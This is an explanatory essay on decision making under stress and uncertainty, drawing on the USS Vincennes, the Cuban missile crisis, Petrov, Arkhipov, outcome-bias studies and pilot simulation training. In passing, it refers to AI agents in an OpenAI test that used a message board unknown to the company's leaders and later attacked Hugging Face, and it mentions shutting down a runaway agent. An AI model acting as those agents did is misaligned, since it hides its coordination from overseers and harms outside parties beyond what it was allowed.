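Most of these participants were not experts, and an hour in a laboratory is much less frightening than a real emergency. Studies of professionals suggest that stress can affect them too. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had 36 police officers respond to videos of suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. When a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at them, the officers were more likely to shoot suspects who were surrendering, although they looked at the same parts of the scene as they did without the threat. The researchers concluded that anxious officers had relied more on what they expected to see. In a 2005 study by Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues, paramedics calculated drug doses less accurately after treating a simulated patient in a stressful emergency.

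Stress may do little harm by favouring habit at an ordinary house fire, where a fire commander's habitual response is usually good. But at Three Mile Island, operators were trained to cut the water supply, so anything that favoured habit made the accident worse.

### How organisations respond to threats

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that groups and organisations react to threats much as individuals do. They take in less information, fall back on familiar routines and leave decisions to fewer people at the top. Staw and colleagues called this threat rigidity and thought it could help against a familiar kind of threat, but would do harm when conditions had changed so much that old routines no longer worked.

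If the theory of threat rigidity is right, a company in an AI crisis will tend to consult fewer people when it most needs to hear from a variety of them. But the theory doesn't explain why OpenAI's leaders restarted their tests without hearing about the agents' message board, because that happened before anyone at the top felt much threat.

Staw and colleagues based their theory of threat rigidity on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, which did not test the whole theory. Other research has found that companies in trouble sometimes search more widely and take bigger risks. Threat rigidity is therefore a danger to watch for, but not one that every threat produces.

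### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military planes used. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and got no answer, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, had it shot down. The plane was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

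The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft had been climbing throughout. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted their instruments to fit that expectation. The anxious police officers may have done the same with what they saw. The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American ship, USS Stark, which did not fire back, and 37 sailors had died.

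The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, said that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. His ship was not in the gun battle, so his account fits the view that stress contributed, but he gave it after learning what the aircraft was. Nobody can separate the effects of stress, haste and expectation in a single event.

Rogers thought he had only minutes to decide because his crew believed a fighter was approaching. The aircraft was actually an airliner on its normal route, so there was no deadline. Time pressure often depends on the diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the hurry may be unnecessary.

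Kahneman and Klein describe the Vincennes as one of the most technologically advanced ships in the Navy, and its crew's mistake as a catastrophic failure of expert decision making. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In 1989, some 30 researchers who studied firefighters, officers, nuclear plant controllers and other professionals met for several days to compare findings. The naturalistic decision making movement, known for admiring experts, emerged from that meeting and owes its start partly to the Vincennes mistake.

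As part of this work, George Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) interviewed officers from the same class of ship. The officers spent much more effort working out what was happening than choosing between actions, which suggests that better displays of the situation would help them more than lists of options. The Navy programme also developed stress training, in which people learn how stress affects them, practise the skills they will need and then use those skills under gradually increasing pressure. In a laboratory experiment by James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas (2001), the benefits of such training lasted when people faced a new source of stress or a new task. Such training may help people keep thinking clearly in an unfamiliar crisis, but it can't teach them what nobody knows yet.

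### When more time is worth its cost

A simple break-even rule, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows when to take more time. Let p be the chance of making the right choice now, q the chance after t more hours of thought, L the loss from a wrong choice and c the cost of each hour's delay. Thinking longer pays if

(q − p) × L > c × t

Suppose a wrong choice does 100 units of harm, and six hours of thought would raise the chance of a right one from 60 to 75 percent. Thinking then reduces the expected harm by 0.15 × 100, or 15 units. The six hours are worth taking if each hour of delay does less than 2.5 units of harm. At 1 unit an hour, the delay does 6 units of harm, less than the 15 that thinking prevents, but at 3 units an hour it does 18.

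A team can also stop partway through the six hours. If the first two hours raised the chance to 70 percent, the team would gain 10 and lose 6, even at 3 an hour. It would gain only 5 from the remaining four hours and lose 12, so it should stop after two.

In a new crisis, q − p, the improvement that further thinking will bring, is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. People can put rough limits on the loss by imagining the worst plausible outcome. The harm from delay is also uncertain, as the Vincennes shows, but people can often reduce it. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause a suspicious activity after 30 minutes limits the harm done while they keep thinking, and President Kennedy's advisers gained days in October 1962 by keeping quiet about the missiles they had found. But to estimate how much better a decision will be after six hours, a team would need a record of similar decisions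 made early and late, and no such record exists for a new type of crisis.

Without such a record, the team can still ask what it could learn in the next six hours and whether any of it would change the decision. An unread log or a specialist who has not yet called back is a good reason to wait. If nobody can name anything like that, waiting six more hours will probably leave the chance of a right choice close to 60 percent.

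## What did deliberation change in the Cuban missile crisis?

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and about fifteen advisers argued in secret for six days about how to respond, and they gave up their first choice, an air strike, in favour of a naval blockade. Kennedy told the public about the missiles on October 22, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove them on October 28. People often cite the crisis as proof that leaders should distrust their first reaction and take time to think.

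The advisers became known as the ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. They included the defence secretary, Robert McNamara; the secretary of state, Dean Rusk; the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy; the attorney general, the president's brother Robert; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Maxwell Taylor. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in 1997, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains a fuller set, so nobody has to rely only on the participants' memories.

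The missiles had surprised most of the government's experts. In September the intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union would gain from putting missiles in Cuba but was unlikely to do it, because that would take a far greater willingness to run risks than it had shown before. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed because the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba didn't fit that conclusion. He could not see why the Soviet Union was sending so many unless it had something there to protect.

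### The first reaction

At the first meeting, Taylor wanted to bomb the missiles without warning, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson also favoured destroying them. Rusk described two options, a quick strike or a warning to allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy raised the possibility of a full invasion. According to the JFK Library transcript, the president concluded that they were "certainly going to do number one", which meant bombing the missile sites. He left open whether to attack airfields or invade as well.

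That evening McNamara suggested a course between diplomacy and attack. The United States would blockade Cuba to keep out further weapons, watch the island openly and threaten the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, shows that he admitted the idea had major defects and that Kennedy went back to comparing air strikes.

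McNamara also said that the missiles did not change the military balance at all. The Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies' specialists thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy cared more about the political effect, because he had publicly promised in September not to accept such missiles. He told the group, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

### How the air strike lost support

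Kennedy had at first imagined a small attack on three sites, but by October 18 new photographs had revealed two more sites, for longer-range missiles, and crates that probably held bombers. McNamara now argued that a strike on the missiles alone would leave aircraft able to attack the east coast of the United States or Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba. He thought that even a strike of 100 flights would grow to 200, and Taylor agreed. Charles Bohlen, a diplomat who specialised in the Soviet Union, had left a note calling a limited, quick action an illusion that would lead step by step to total war with Cuba. The prospect of a larger strike at first moved McNamara and Taylor towards invasion. It helped the case for a blockade only by ruling out the small strike, which had seemed the easiest option.

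The expected number of Soviet deaths mattered more. McNamara expected a strike to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens and thought Khrushchev would then have to respond strongly. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, called this by far the strongest argument against a strike. He preferred a blockade and thought the Soviets would probably respect it, especially if it had a legal basis.

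George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared a strike without warning to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy said Ball had "a hell of a good point" and asked what kind of country would do such a thing. After the president left the room, Bundy asked whether anyone supported a blockade without a strike. Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy said they did. Robert Kennedy then pressed McNamara on the plan's main weakness, that the Soviets could finish the missiles already in Cuba despite the blockade. McNamara had no good answer except to negotiate.

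The group had spent two days comparing American actions without working through what would follow each one. McNamara proposed that separate teams study the blockade and the strike, list the likely Soviet responses to each and decide how to reduce the damage. "This is what we haven't done," he said. Around midnight Kennedy dictated a summary for his own records, noting that opinion had "obviously switched" from a strike to a blockade.

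The switch was less tidy than the summary suggests.

| | October 16 | October 18 | October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | Intended at least to bomb the missiles | Reported a consensus for a blockade | Leaned towards a blockade but kept the strike open |
| Robert McNamara | Suggested a blockade as a middle course | Began by saying only invasion made military sense, ended leaning towards a blockade | Opposed a strike |
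| Robert Kennedy | Raised a full invasion | Supported a blockade but doubted it would stop the building | Opposed a surprise attack |
| McGeorge Bundy | Saw political advantages in a small strike | Argued for doing nothing | Argued for a surprise strike |
| Maxwell Taylor | Wanted a surprise strike, wary of invasion | Thought only diplomacy or occupation could stop the build-up | Supported a strike |

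More thought led people in different directions. Bundy took three positions in four days. He first feared that if the US launched a strike, the West would lose Berlin, the divided city deep inside communist East Germany. Then, during a sleepless night, he decided that only a strike would settle the matter.

### The confidence of the Joint Chiefs

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on the morning of October 19. The Chiefs agreed on a massive air strike without warning, but not on whether to invade afterwards. General Curtis LeMay of the air force said that a blockade would lead right into war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He expected no Soviet reprisal after a strike if the United States made clear it would fight for Berlin. General Earle Wheeler of the army said that combining a strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk. Kennedy replied that he saw no satisfactory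 alternative, because he expected the Soviets to answer almost any American move by moving against Berlin.

The Chiefs knew a great deal about bombing. When Kennedy asked how well a strike would work, LeMay could guarantee hitting the missile sites, and Taylor warned that no strike would destroy everything. They had no comparable knowledge of how Khrushchev would react. LeMay sounded just as sure about that, but his main evidence was that the Soviets had backed down before when the United States stood firm, as in Lebanon in 1958. American troops had landed there unopposed, and nobody had bombed Soviet soldiers. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that experts are skilled at some tasks in their field but not at others.

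Civilians also drew on earlier cases. Ball compared the crisis to Pearl Harbor, Rusk to the outbreak of the First World War, and Kennedy repeatedly to 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed a revolt in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. Each comparison supported a different policy, which suggests that none of the cases was similar enough to show which policy was right.

General David Shoup of the Marines, one of the Joint Chiefs, questioned whether the missiles in Cuba justified an attack. He asked how Americans could reconcile attacking Cuba with having lived for months under a larger threat from missiles in the Soviet Union. He still concluded that if Kennedy wanted to remove the missiles from Cuba, he should use enough force to do it properly.

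Kennedy had already dictated a note of the consensus for a blockade the night before this meeting, though Time magazine presents the recording of the meeting as the key to how he reached his decision. Naftali and Zelikow think that the Chiefs, and perhaps Bundy's change of mind, left him less sure of the blockade. He asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open and his brother to pull the group together. On October 20 he decided to begin with a blockade. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor told the other Chiefs the next day that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the White House and that an air strike was still in the offing.

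The Chiefs had discussed the missiles for as long as the ExComm had, and Taylor carried arguments between the two groups, but the Chiefs ended the week close to where they had begun. Time to talk was therefore not enough to change minds. The ExComm also had diplomats who knew the Soviet Union well and members whose jobs did not commit them to a military answer.

### What the days of secrecy bought

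McNamara guessed on the first day that the secret would last about a week, and it did. Kennedy kept to his campaign schedule, Bundy suggested describing the meetings as budget reviews, and the group moved one evening session to the president's living quarters so reporters would not notice. Because Khrushchev did not know what the Americans had found, he had no reason to issue a threat he would have to honour. Analysts used the time to study thousands of feet of new film.

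Deliberating delayed a possible strike less than it seems, because the armed forces were preparing at the same time and needed most of those days anyway. LeMay said on October 19 that the strike could happen on October 21 at the earliest and that the best date was October 23, the day after Kennedy's speech.

But waiting also gave the Soviets time to ready their missiles, which made a strike steadily less viable by McNamara's own rule. He had insisted on October 16 that any strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire. Three days later analysts judged that two sites were ready, though he doubted it, and by the end of the crisis they thought all 24 medium-range launchers were ready.

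Secrecy also kept out people who might have corrected the group. The Soviets' mobile missiles were far too large to move into dense woods, but LeMay, Taylor and others believed they could quickly be hidden there. Thompson reasoned that since the Soviets had left them in the open, they must want to negotiate. Officials took several more days to realise the mistake. Allies also had almost no say. A message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arrived only hours before Kennedy's speech. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* record Kennedy saying that it contained the best argument for taking no action.

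### What nobody in the room knew

On October 18 McNamara warned that every attack plan assumed there were no usable nuclear weapons in Cuba, and that the plans would have to change if there might be any. The assumption was false, because the Soviet Union had already delivered warheads for the medium-range missiles and nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons for battlefield use by short-range rockets, cruise missiles and bombers. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov first told Americans publicly about the tactical weapons in 1992, at a conference in Havana. About 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, roughly four times as many as American intelligence estimated at the time.

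An air strike ordered on the first reaction would have missed the missile sites that analysts had not yet found. If an invasion had followed, as the Chiefs' plans allowed, American troops would have met a far larger Soviet force than they expected, armed with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether that force would have used them. An early strike would have come before October 22, when Moscow told its commander not to use them without permission, and historians dispute what authority he had until then.

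The days of discussion did not uncover any of this. The ExComm avoided the danger without knowing how great it was, mainly because a blockade did not begin by killing Soviet soldiers and left the option of a strike later. The blockade had hidden dangers too, since nearby Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

### Robert Kennedy's version and the tapes

Much of the crisis's reputation as a model of good deliberation comes from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). Kennedy describes passing the president a note that compared the planned air strike to Pearl Harbor. He also writes that the group spoke as equals and spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else.

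Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the memoir with the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he calls the claim about morality completely untrue. He also shows that Robert Kennedy was raising the possibility of invasion when he said that bombing would kill an awful lot of people, a remark often quoted as evidence of his early caution. Reviewers of Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* say it portrays Robert Kennedy as a consistent hardliner.

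The tapes support most of this criticism, but Stern sometimes overcorrects. He quotes McNamara's call for a full invasion to dispute the memoir's claim that McNamara became an early supporter of the blockade. McNamara did call for an invasion on October 18, but by the end of that meeting he was leaning towards a blockade. Robert Kennedy also told the others that day that he supported a blockade, but he was no more consistent than McNamara and returned to invasion and bombing later in the crisis.

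The group also had less influence on the final settlement than on the blockade. On October 27 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers wanted to refuse. Kennedy, who had suggested such an offer on October 18, overruled them, and that evening his brother secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles. Only a few members of the ExComm knew. If the trade helped end the crisis, Kennedy deserves most of the credit.

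### Better judgment, or luck?

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for a strike, reviewed Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis in 1969 and attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". He had a motive to credit luck, since otherwise he would have had to admit that he had been wrong. But the peaceful outcome doesn't prove he was wrong, because the blockade might still have carried a high risk of war. Judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could know at the time is called outcome bias.

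Deliberation helped Kennedy and his advisers compare their options more than it helped them predict what the Soviets would do. The recordings are better evidence of this than the outcome. Between October 16 and October 20, the group realized that a small strike would probably grow, counted the Soviets it would kill, and found an option that most of them had not considered on the first morning. They made these improvements before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Their forecasts improved much less. Kennedy expected a blockade of Cuba to bring a blockade of Berlin, which never came, and Thompson doubted that Khrushchev would ever just back down.

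One crisis cannot show how often deliberation helps. A strike on the first weekend of the crisis might also have ended without a nuclear war, and nobody can rerun October 1962 to find out. The crisis is famous partly because it ended well. Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy and several of the same advisers had discussed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs for weeks before approving it, and the invasion failed within three days. That failure helped bring about the missile crisis. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) reports that Stern holds Kennedy's administration substantially responsible for the missile crisis.

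## Do famous correct gut decisions show that intuition works?

A good outcome is weak evidence of good judgment, but people tend to give it too much weight. Kennedy's advisers look wise partly because the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully, and individuals can gain a reputation for wisdom in the same way. Many people credit two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with preventing a nuclear war by trusting their own judgment when they had only minutes to decide, and such stories make intuition look reliable.

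### How the ending changes the verdict

Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people everything a decision maker had known, so that the outcome gave them no further information for judging the decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. The man survives in one version of the case and dies in another.

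Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, they rated a doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists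 no other attempt to repeat the study. The replication used a single medical case, so it can't show how large the effect is in other cases.

People can show outcome bias even when they believe that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students, and seven said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it had. In the replication, 44 people said that the outcome should not affect their ratings but still gave higher ratings after a success.

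Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments shows that people may even prefer the worse decision maker. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the deck held fewer red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost the first draw therefore made the better choice by switching. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

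Outcome bias can also distort what experts learn. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one from which they could learn little. Experts who draw a lesson from every result will base some of their intuition on luck.

A related error, hindsight bias, changes how likely an event seems. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who knew what had happened thought it had been more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. In the heart case, the outcome affected people's verdicts even though everyone knew the risk was 8 percent. After a real crisis, both errors can bias judgments of a decision in the same direction.

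Outcomes are still fair evidence of a decision's quality when nobody knows what the decision maker knew, or when the decision maker has a reason to hide it. In those cases, Baron and Hershey consider it reasonable to suspect that a disaster resulted from a bad decision.

### Petrov's feeling and his reasons

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov was supposed to confirm the attack to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

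"I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov said, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. RFE/RL also reports three reasons he gave: five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, he didn't entirely trust the new system, and ground-based radars had not confirmed the launches. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he also said that the warning had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he doubted a real one could have come through them so clearly.

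Petrov could not have judged from earlier cases whether a nuclear attack was under way, because the United States had never attacked the Soviet Union. His training and his own logic led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. But he knew the computers well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms, spent most of his time adjusting its software, and worked with a system that had gone into service before it was fully ready. His feeling that the alarm was false may therefore have been skilled recognition of a malfunction.

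Petrov was also far from certain. In an interview carried by the Sun Journal in 2004, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that Petrov put the chances at 50-50 and didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Someone who thinks the odds are even can still have good reason to call an alarm false if confirming a false one could do more harm than missing a real one. This is a judgment about consequences and doesn't require an accurate hunch about the missiles.

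Temperament and luck probably mattered too. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. Nobody can check what they would have done, but if he was right, another officer on duty could have reported an attack.

Even if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, war would not necessarily have followed. At least three higher levels of command stood between him and any decision to act, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after an attack had landed. If he had made that report and a superior had rejected it, few people would know his name.

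Petrov gave all his explanations years later, when he knew he had been right. A record made that night would help separate his reasons from his later understanding of them, but he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other and did not fill in his logbook as events unfolded. His superiors reprimanded him for this omission.

### What happened aboard B-59

The evidence about Arkhipov is weaker. On October 27, 1962, American warships near Cuba were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo. In the popular story, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, refused to agree. Peace News quotes Thomas Blanton, who directs an American archive of declassified documents, as saying in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world".

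That story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes heat of 45°C or more, men fainting, and explosions beside the hull as the Americans dropped practice depth charges. Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a veto or report what Arkhipov said. The order itself is disputed, since the National Security Archive notes that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given it.

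Later accounts place the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. According to the National Security Archive (2022), American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to Peace News, the signal was an apology for the plane's behaviour, sent from the destroyer Cony. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the Cony, as another hero.

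None of the Soviet submariners behind this version saw the exchange on the tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. Peace News points out that both versions may be true, because Savitsky could have ordered the torpedo readied twice, once underwater and once on the surface.

In his only known public account, a 1997 speech (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*), Arkhipov says nothing about his own part or about a nuclear torpedo. He says the captain could have ordered a dive "instinctively, without contemplation", but the searchlights had blinded the captain and he couldn't give any order. By the time he could see again, it was clear the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov resented the press coverage and wanted to defend the navy's reputation, so his silence doesn't disprove the other accounts.

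If the account of events on the surface is right, Arkhipov succeeded mainly because he had better information. He could see the signals, which naval officers learn to read in ordinary training. He also stayed calm, and the blocked stairway gave him time. No account describes him as having a hunch. The clearest gut reaction came from Savitsky, whom Orlov calls an experienced submariner, and it was wrong.

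### The hunches nobody retells

Three weeks before Petrov's false alarm, a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. People remember the decision to fire as a blunder, as they do the Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner five years later. They rarely count either one when judging officers' intuition, because they credit intuition only for hunches that prove correct. Nobody recorded the many other hunches, right and wrong, that had no serious consequences. A collection of famous successes therefore can't show how often intuition is right.

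Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose that 20 percent of decision makers are skilled and right 90 percent of the time, while the rest are guessing and right half the time. If s is the share who are skilled and a is how often they are right, the chance that someone with k correct calls in a row is skilled is

P = s·aᵏ / (s·aᵏ + (1 − s)·0.5ᵏ)

After one correct call, the chance that the person is skilled is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 31 percent, so the person is still more likely to be a lucky guesser. After five correct calls in a row, the chance is 83 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a less predictable environment, in which even skilled people are right only 60 percent of the time.

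| What is known about the person | Chance of skill if skilled people are right 90% of the time | Chance of skill if they are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| One correct call | 31% | 23% |
| Five correct calls in a row | 83% | 38% |
| One wrong call | 5% | 17% |

These figures assume that an observer sees every call. Suppose instead that each person makes five calls and the public hears only about the correct ones. Nearly everyone will have at least one, including 97 percent of the guessers. Hearing that someone made a correct call then raises the chance that they are skilled from 20 percent to only about 20.5 percent, even if skilled people are right 90 percent of the time.

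A streak of correct guesses is also weaker evidence of skill if someone went looking for it. If 1,000 people with no skill each made five guesses with 50-50 odds, about 31 would get all five right. A journalist who found one of them could accurately report a remarkable streak that was due only to luck.

When skilled people are usually right, one failure is stronger evidence about a person's skill than one success. The failure lowers the chance that the person is skilled from 20 percent to 5. But a failure is much weaker evidence in an environment that is hard to predict, where skilled people often fail too. An unprecedented crisis is probably such an environment, so a single call made in one, right or wrong, is poor evidence of whether someone is skilled.

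A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. If 100 doctors each correctly recommend a heart operation with an 8% death rate to one patient, about eight of the patients will die from it. People may judge those patients' doctors more harshly than the other 92, though all 100 made the same decision. People could make the same mistake when judging OpenAI's staff, who let a test continue before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

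### Judging a crisis decision fairly

Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, reviewers should analyse it again from the decision maker's point of view at the time. To do that, reviewers need a record, made before anyone knew the outcome, of what people knew, which options they considered, how likely they thought each result was and why they chose as they did. Kennedy's tapes provide much of this for the missile crisis, while historians of Petrov's decision have to rely on his memory.

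Reviewers could also read the record and write down their verdict before learning how the crisis ended. This wouldn't work for a famous case, but a company could do it for an internal incident by choosing reviewers who hadn't heard about it. Aiyer and colleagues cite some evidence that drawing attention to decision makers' intentions before asking for a verdict reduces outcome bias.

Successful decisions deserve as much scrutiny as failed ones. Baron and Hershey observe that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well, so a reckless decision that succeeds may go unexamined and become a model for the next one.

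Near misses are further cases in which a poor decision or a faulty system did no lasting harm. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a series of them. On May 28, 1980, displays at two American command centres briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 incoming missiles. Staff apparently dismissed this as a random failure and called no emergency conference. They were right that there was no attack, but the fault was real and recurred six days later.

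On June 3 the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. NORAD, which analysed the warning data, had detected no launches, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty 47-cent computer chip had caused the false warning. It caused another on June 6, and the crews started their engines again.

Both alerts ended without harm, but what people knew at the time gives a reason to judge them differently. Starting the engines on June 3 was a reversible precaution, taken when nobody yet understood the warning. By June 6, staff knew that the system was producing false warnings, yet Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other centres had agreed that there was no attack.

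NORAD said random failures of this kind happened two or three times a year. Nobody recorded them before June 1980, so there is no way to find out how many earlier ones the staff judged correctly, or how quickly.

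## Can simulation build intuition for events that have never happened?

Near misses are too rare and too poorly recorded for anyone to learn much from them. People who may have to handle a crisis can practise on invented ones instead. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that many will never face, and officials, researchers and company staff now rehearse AI crises in tabletop exercises.

Trainees get quick, clear feedback from a simulator, but they can learn only the relationships its designers built into it, and they can't tell from the exercise whether those relationships are true. This is why the simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators rewarded the wrong response.

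A simple model with invented numbers shows the risk. Suppose that a crisis demands a choice between two actions, and that v is the chance that the simulator's designers are right about which one works. Trainees choose the action that works in the simulator with probability t, which rises with practice. In a real crisis, their chance of choosing correctly is

a = v·t + (1 − v)·(1 − t)

Suppose trainees practise choosing between two responses in a simulator, and their scores rise from 60 to 90 percent. If the answer the simulator counts as correct would also be right in a real crisis 90 percent of the time, their accuracy in real crises rises from 58 to 82 percent. If it would be right half the time, their accuracy stays at 50 percent however much they practise. If it would be right only 30 percent of the time, the same practice lowers their accuracy from 46 to 34 percent. Trainees see the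 same improvement in their scores in all three cases, so they probably become equally confident.

Practice might still help people handle an event nobody foresaw if it teaches them how to respond to surprise in general, for instance by gathering information before they act. That skill might still be useful if the simulation rehearsed the wrong scenario, whereas skill at handling one particular event would not be. Research on pilots offers some evidence about both kinds of skill.

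### Pilots who knew what was coming

In several fatal crashes, pilots failed to use skills they had practised many times. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams suspected that training had become too predictable. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their study, first published in 2013, in which 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from the standard training programme, both in the familiar form and without warning. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unannounced.

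The pilots had practised responding to emergencies far more than recognising them. According to Inside Science, a news service, pilots can often guess what will happen in simulator sessions because they follow a pattern. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) studied recovery from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and found that airline pilots followed the procedure less well when the stall surprised them. An AI company that tells its staff when they will practise shutting down a runaway agent could likewise overestimate how well they would respond without warning.

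### Varied practice and a new problem

Landman's group then tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 17 years' experience, flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Each practised for about half an hour, over 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers told ten pilots in advance what would fail and had them repeat almost identical runs. For the other ten, they mixed the types of failure, varied the wind and the timing of the failures, and explained each failure only after the pilot had faced it.

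Pilots with varied practice generally took longer to work out what was wrong during training, but they did far better in the final test. In that test, one engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder almost stopped working. The pilots had practised with each failure but had never had to land with both. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three in that group added power when the aircraft stopped responding, which made the uneven thrust worse.

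The groups were small, and the test came too soon after practice to show whether the benefit lasts. But the difference was large, even though the researchers had moved three of the more experienced pilots into the group that did worse.

The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. Those with varied practice identified the fault in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were comparable, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the two results suggest that varied practice taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, not how to handle surprises of every kind. They could apply that knowledge to a new problem because the simulator's physics was roughly right.

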